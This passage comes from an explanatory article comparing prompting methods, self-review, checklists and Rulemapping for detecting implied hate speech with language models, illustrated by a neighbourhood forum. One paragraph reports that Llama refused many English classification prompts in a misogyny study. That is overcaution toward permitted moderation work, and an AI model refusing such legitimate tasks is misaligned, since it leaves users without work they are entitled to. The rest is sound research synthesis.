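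This subtraction is exact only if the strict prompt catches every post that the guideline prompt catches. Suppose the strict prompt catches 14 posts that the guideline prompt misses, and the guideline prompt catches 5 that the strict prompt misses. The difference is still 9, but the evidence is weaker. If the criteria had no effect and each disagreement was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about 6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for 9 to 0. The owner should compare the prompts post by post and give the readers all 14 posts. Repeating the test with each prompt reworded would also help, because even a change of punctuation altered some verdicts in the Spotify experiment.

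### Asking for the unstated claim

In *SoftHateBench*, detection rose sharply when the researchers added the unstated premise to the text. An obvious remedy is to have the model write out the premise itself before it gives a verdict, so that it judges an explicit accusation.

Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, tested this on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and 2,409 English messages, all chosen because their misogyny was implicit. The model first wrote down either the text's implied assumptions or its implicit claim and warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the statement that links a claim to the reasons for it. The table gives recall with and without worked examples in the prompt.

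| Prompt | Llama3-8B, Italian | Llama3-8B, English | Mistral-7B, Italian | Mistral-7B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, verdict only | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.050 | 0.319 |
| No examples, assumptions first | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.050 | 0.259 |
| No examples, claim and warrant first | 0.557 | 0.452 | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| Examples, verdict only | 0.738 | 0.719 | 0.259 | 0.416 |
| Examples, assumptions first | 0.480 | 0.616 | 0.461 | 0.685 |
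| Examples, claim and warrant first | 0.725 | 0.594 | 0.556 | 0.604 |

Llama's recall was lower than with the matching verdict-only prompt in all eight comparisons, while Mistral's was higher in six of eight. Llama produced the best result in both languages when the prompt included examples and did not ask for the unstated claim.

However, Llama's results are a poor test of the remedy. When Muti and colleagues asked for implied assumptions, Llama usually gave only a verdict, and it stated the assumptions for just 87 Italian and 71 English messages. It also refused many of the English prompts, and the researchers counted each refusal as a miss. If they had counted refusals as correct, Llama's recall with examples and assumptions would have been 0.913 in English, the highest of all. Llama never refused in Italian, so refusals don't explain the drop there.

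Muti and colleagues checked the statements for 150 messages in each language, using one of the better prompts for each, and found that only about a third of the Italian statements and half of the English ones were right. Many of the English errors involved jokes. In one, a man writes that his wife gets angry when he calls her pet names, and that "sandwich making machine" is apparently sexist. The model described this as a personal interaction that made no generalisation about women. The researchers sorted 174 errors, and in only 7 of them the model stated the misogynous assumption correctly but then denied that the text was misogynous. Most of the errors were therefore failures of comprehension, at least for these two small models.

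Writing out the reasoning also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. One Italian comment calls a woman a happy, anorexic liar. When asked to reason about it, the model answered that anorexia affects both men and women, although the feminine ending of the Italian word shows that the target is a woman. Muti and colleagues found other cases in which the model treated a remark about women as one about people in general. On the neighbourhood forum, a model might similarly clear the post on the grounds that anyone can steal a bicycle.

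Because every message was misogynous, the study also can't show how many false alarms such a prompt would cause. A model told to look for an unstated accusation might find one in the harmless post about the shed's new roof. Guided-CoT, which tells the model to look for sarcasm and coded language, provides better evidence for this kind of prompt because its gains are in F1, which accounts for false alarms.

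### Adding background knowledge

Some of the Italian statements were wrong because the model lacked a fact. One commenter wrote that "Pozzi" had been better and had done the same job, though she didn't sing. Moana Pozzi was a porn actress, so the comment is a sexual insult, but the model concluded that Pozzi was the better singer.

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* describes an attempt to supply such facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a short background note for each of 21,480 tweets, explaining obscure names, relevant events, and any sarcasm or implicit meaning. The instructions didn't mention hate speech, to reduce the risk that the note would give away the answer. A small classifier trained on labelled tweets then used the tweet and its note to decide whether the tweet was hateful.

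Macro F1 rose from 0.72 without the notes to 0.75 with them. On a separate set of misogynous and harmless memes, it rose from 0.79 to 0.85. The method worked best when the classifier received the tweet and the note as two separate inputs. When Gemini rewrote the tweet to include the background, macro F1 was 0.71, slightly worse than with no background.

The notes also caused new errors. Of about 4,300 test tweets, the classifier missed 158 hateful ones that it had caught without the notes, and flagged 187 harmless ones that it had not flagged before. Some of the missed tweets were openly hostile, including one calling for all Christians to be killed. The researchers suggest that a long, neutral explanation can make such a tweet look descriptive. One of the harmless tweets flagged was a warning about what joining the far-right "groypers" does to a person's life. The note for that tweet had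 described the movement's white nationalism.

A language model that applies a guideline may not benefit in the same way. The small classifier knew little about the world, so the notes gave it new information. A model that writes its own note already has that information, so the note helps only if the model would not otherwise have used it. Gemini also did better on the memes when it classified them directly, with a macro F1 of 0.86, but it reached only 0.70 on the tweets. Background from outside the model, such as a moderator's list of local allusions, could help more, but this experiment did not include any.

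### Choosing examples

Labelled examples can show a model that a guideline covers hints as well as slurs. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, chose different examples for each post, using the same collection of tweets and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their method first looks for labelled tweets about the same or a similar group. It switches to tweets with similar wording if the first set shares too few words with the post and the model has based its verdict on a quoted phrase of only one to three words. The second condition in effect checks automatically whether the model is relying on surface cues.

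| Examples in the prompt | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Harmless tweets flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 76.0 | 34.0 |
| Eight at random | 59.7 | 75.7 | 32.1 |
| Eight with similar wording | 64.7 | 74.7 | 25.6 |
| Eight chosen by the full method | 68.3 | 77.7 | 22.6 |

The full method raised precision by almost 10 percentage points but recall by less than 2. Well-chosen examples therefore helped mainly by stopping the model from flagging harmless tweets that mention sensitive subjects. The model still missed more than a fifth of the hateful tweets. Dropping either of the method's two conditions removed most of its advantage over choosing examples by similar wording alone.

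One of the remaining misses was a tweet that reads, "I have even less sympathy for refugees now," which the dataset labels hateful. The model had seen a hateful example about refugees but called the tweet a personal opinion that did not promote discrimination or xenophobia. This looks like over-literal reading, because the model cleared the tweet for lacking particular kinds of hostility. However, Kim and Lee did not compare prompts with and without a guideline, and the tweet is ambiguous enough that some readers would agree with the model.

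### Having a second model call review the verdict

If a model's first verdict is too literal, a second model call might catch the error. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, tested such a review on emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discuss whether projects are doing well. GPT-4o first decided whether each of 3,149 emails used any of six arguments, such as one about the quality of a project's mentors. Its F1 on test emails had been between 0.74 and 1.00. But when one of the researchers checked 60 positive labels per argument from the full collection, between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the argument.

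In the second call, GPT-4o received the email, the definition and the first call's reasons, and had to confirm or overturn the label. Its instructions described two common errors: ignoring the limits of the definition, and mistaking a discussion about a criterion for a use of it, much as a careless moderator might mistake the refugee mother's quotation of a slur for an insult. The second call could overturn a label only if none of the original reasons held up.

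Dunivin and colleagues used the second call for the four arguments with the most false alarms. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentors, from 0.52 to 0.69 for a project's technical and market appeal, and by 0.04 and 0.05 for the other two. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers wrote the review instructions after studying errors in some of the same emails they used for scoring.

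The review covered only positive labels, so it could correct false alarms but could not restore anything the first call had missed. It also created some new misses. For mentors, the published rates imply that it removed 27 of 32 wrong labels but also 7 of 28 correct ones. On the neighbourhood forum, the Mill Street post would never reach the second call if the first had cleared it.

Dunivin and colleagues suggest having the first call flag texts generously, so that the second can review borderline cases. The forum owner could use the open question in the first call and the guideline in the second. But if the model reads the guideline too literally in the second call, it will clear the insinuations flagged in the first.

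The researchers also outline a reversed review, which they did not test. The second call would reread cleared texts and flag any that it found a valid reason to flag. This could catch hostile texts that the first call missed, but false alarms might outnumber correct flags where hostile posts are rare. Suppose the model has cleared 10,000 posts, of which 100 are insinuations. If the review catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts, it adds 198 false alarms, and fewer than a quarter of its new flags are right.

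### Ten questions and a decision tree

The remedies so far try to make the model consider more than the listed criteria. Other researchers instead split the judgement into more, smaller questions, but don't have the language model combine the answers.

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, have a model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text, each in a separate call. The questions cover:

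- whether the text targets a protected group
- whether it is derogatory or hostile
- slurs
- dehumanisation
- blaming a group for problems or wrongdoing
- calls for discrimination or exclusion
- threats or wishes of harm
- incitement to violence
- whether the author endorses the message or is quoting, reporting or joking
- whether a reasonable member of the group would feel attacked

Each question comes with a short explanation and a few examples, and the prompt contains no question about whether the text is hate speech. The ten answers then go to a decision tree, a simple program, trained on labelled texts, that reaches a verdict through a series of yes-or-no branches. One path might lead from "no slur" through "no threat" and "blames a group" to "hateful".

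Girón and colleagues compared this method with asking the same models directly whether a text was hate speech. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The checklist did better in 37 of 40 comparisons across eight models and five datasets, even though the decision tree had been trained on datasets other than the one being tested. With Mistral 24B, for example, AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on one set of social media posts and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck.

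The comparison gives the checklist an advantage, because the direct question used no examples and no training on labelled texts. AUC also doesn't show how many hateful texts the method misses or how many harmless ones it flags at the threshold a platform would use. Girón and colleagues don't report separate results for implied hostility. The method also costs more to run, because it takes ten calls per text.

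### What an outside rule can and cannot fix

A language model may list its findings about a text but never put them together, which is one form of compartmentalised reasoning. A decision tree can prevent this by combining the model's answers according to the same rules every time. If the labelled texts show that blaming a group is usually hostile when the author means it, the tree can flag sincere blame even if there is no slur or threat.

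However, a yes-or-no answer discards weak signals. In the earlier example, combining the Mill Street post's four low scores was enough to flag it. If the model has to answer yes or no, all four become "no", and the tree has nothing to combine. A program that received the model's probabilities could still combine them.

No rule can make up for a missing question, because the program never sees the text. Let z be the list of answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let f be the rule that turns them into a verdict. With the forum's four criteria:

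z(post about the shed becoming unsafe) = (0, 0, 0, 0)

z(post about the shed's new roof) = (0, 0, 0, 0)

Any f must classify both posts the same way. The question in *xList-Hate* about blaming a group could distinguish them if the model detects the implication well enough to answer "yes". But the ten questions will always miss some other implications.

The question about how a member of the group would feel comes closest to asking for an overall reading of the text, but the trained trees made little use of it. They relied mainly on the questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. Girón and colleagues believe the broader questions add little because severe hostility already implies a target and a hostile tone. That is plausible for openly hateful texts. But when a text only insinuates hostility, the question about a member's feelings may be the only one answered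 "yes", and a tree trained mostly on open hostility could learn to ignore it.

### Rulemapping and the German incitement law

With Rulemapping, a legal expert writes the combining rule instead of training it. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, applies the method to Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code. In simplified form, the rule is:

illegal = (incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures) AND could disturb the public peace AND targets a protected group, a section of the population, or an individual because of such membership

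A language model answers each part separately, with a short summary of the relevant law, and ordinary program logic combines the answers. A legal researcher spent about three hours building the rule and another four or five refining it on about 50 other cases.

For comparison, von Cossel also tested two other prompts. One gave the models the full legal text, definitions and logical structure all at once and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other was short and only named the section. The table shows precision, then recall, on 868 German posts that two lay annotators had labelled the same way.

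| Model | Rulemapping | Full legal prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

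Rulemapping raised far fewer false alarms than the full legal prompt but usually missed more illegal posts. Judging from the scores, about 80 of the 868 posts were illegal. On that estimate, GPT-4o caught 79 of them with the full legal prompt and raised about 150 false alarms. With Rulemapping, it caught 67 and raised about 14. GPT-5 mini caught all of the illegal posts with the full legal prompt but only about 11 with Rulemapping.

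The large losses are possible because a single wrong "no" on a required element makes the final verdict "no". If a model correctly recognises each of three required elements 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it recognises all three only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Such errors are more likely when a text only hints at hostility, because it may leave both the attack and the target unstated. Von Cossel acknowledges this weakness but regards strictness as an advantage in law, where a court can't skip an element of the offence.

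The full legal prompt did not make most of these models too literal. Five of the six still caught at least 93% of the illegal posts, and their most common error was flagging offensive posts that the section does not prohibit. For example, most of the models flagged Holocaust denial, which falls under another subsection. The exception was Mistral Large, whose recall fell from 0.89 with the short prompt to 0.69 with the full one. Its precision rose, however, so it may only have become more cautious about flagging posts.

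The test favours Rulemapping over an overall judgement because the official labels were made in a similar way. Annotators answered 15 questions about each post, and a logical rule turned their answers into the label. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, so an independent test would be valuable. On a smaller set of 102 posts labelled by one legal expert, GPT-4o with Rulemapping caught 8 of the 9 illegal posts with 5 false alarms. The full legal prompt caught all 9 with 22 false alarms.

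Von Cossel proposes using a plain prompt to find possible violations and Rulemapping to check them. This would suit a forum that removes posts only on fixed legal grounds. It would not help with a post that is hostile but legal, which is a guideline gap. One of von Cossel's examples is a post that calls ethnic Germans a subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out. By von Cossel's analysis, the post meets two of the three requirements but is not punishable under this provision, because an attack on the majority population is not suited to disturbing the public peace.

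### Writing a guideline that covers hints

A forum owner who wants a model to catch insinuations can write the guideline to make this clear. A revised version for the neighbourhood forum might read:

> Residents should be able to use this forum without facing hostility because of their origin. Slurs, threats, calls for exclusion and dehumanising comparisons are common signs of such hostility, but the list is not complete. Authors can also express hostility through irony, or by placing two facts side by side to suggest blame. Flag "Funny how my parcels started vanishing when that family arrived", but do not flag "My parcels started vanishing in March. Has anyone else had this?" or a post that quotes an insult in order to report it. Then reread the whole post and consider what a resident who knows this town would take the author to be saying about people of a particular origin. If that is hostile,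 flag the post even if it contains none of the listed signs.

This wording is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The evidence for its parts varies:

| Advice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose, and whether the list is complete | Mostly opinion | The codebook audit improved some scores by clarifying unclear rules, but not on hate speech, and it did not test a statement of purpose |
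| State that hostility can be implied | Tested, mixed results | The implicit clause in the modular definitions clearly helped one small model, hardly affected another and slightly hurt a third |
| Give labelled examples | Tested, mainly reduces false alarms | Kim and Lee chose new examples for each post, which a fixed guideline cannot do |
| Include harmless posts that look similar | Practitioners' opinion | Dunivin and colleagues recommend boundary cases and negative examples but did not measure their separate effect |
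| End with a question about the whole text | Indirect evidence | Removing the Guided-CoT steps on sarcasm, purpose and stance lowered F1, but nobody tested a final question by itself |
| Keep the required answer format simple | Practitioners' opinion | Dunivin and colleagues dropped a rigid format because it seemed to distract the model from the overall decision |

Because the final question gives the model more freedom, a model that already flags too much may treat any mention of refugees as a hint of hostility. An owner who can train the model could also use moderators' explanations as training examples, though in the flour study these explanations helped GPT-4o more than Gemini.

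After revising the guideline, the owner should repeat the three-prompt test with new posts, because a guideline written to catch 9 particular insinuations will probably catch those 9 even if it misses others. The new posts should include a random sample from the forum, where false alarms matter more than in a test set in which one post in five is hostile. If the model wrongly flags 6% of harmless posts, as it did with the guideline prompt in the invented test, a forum with 10,000 harmless posts a month will have 600 false alarms to review.
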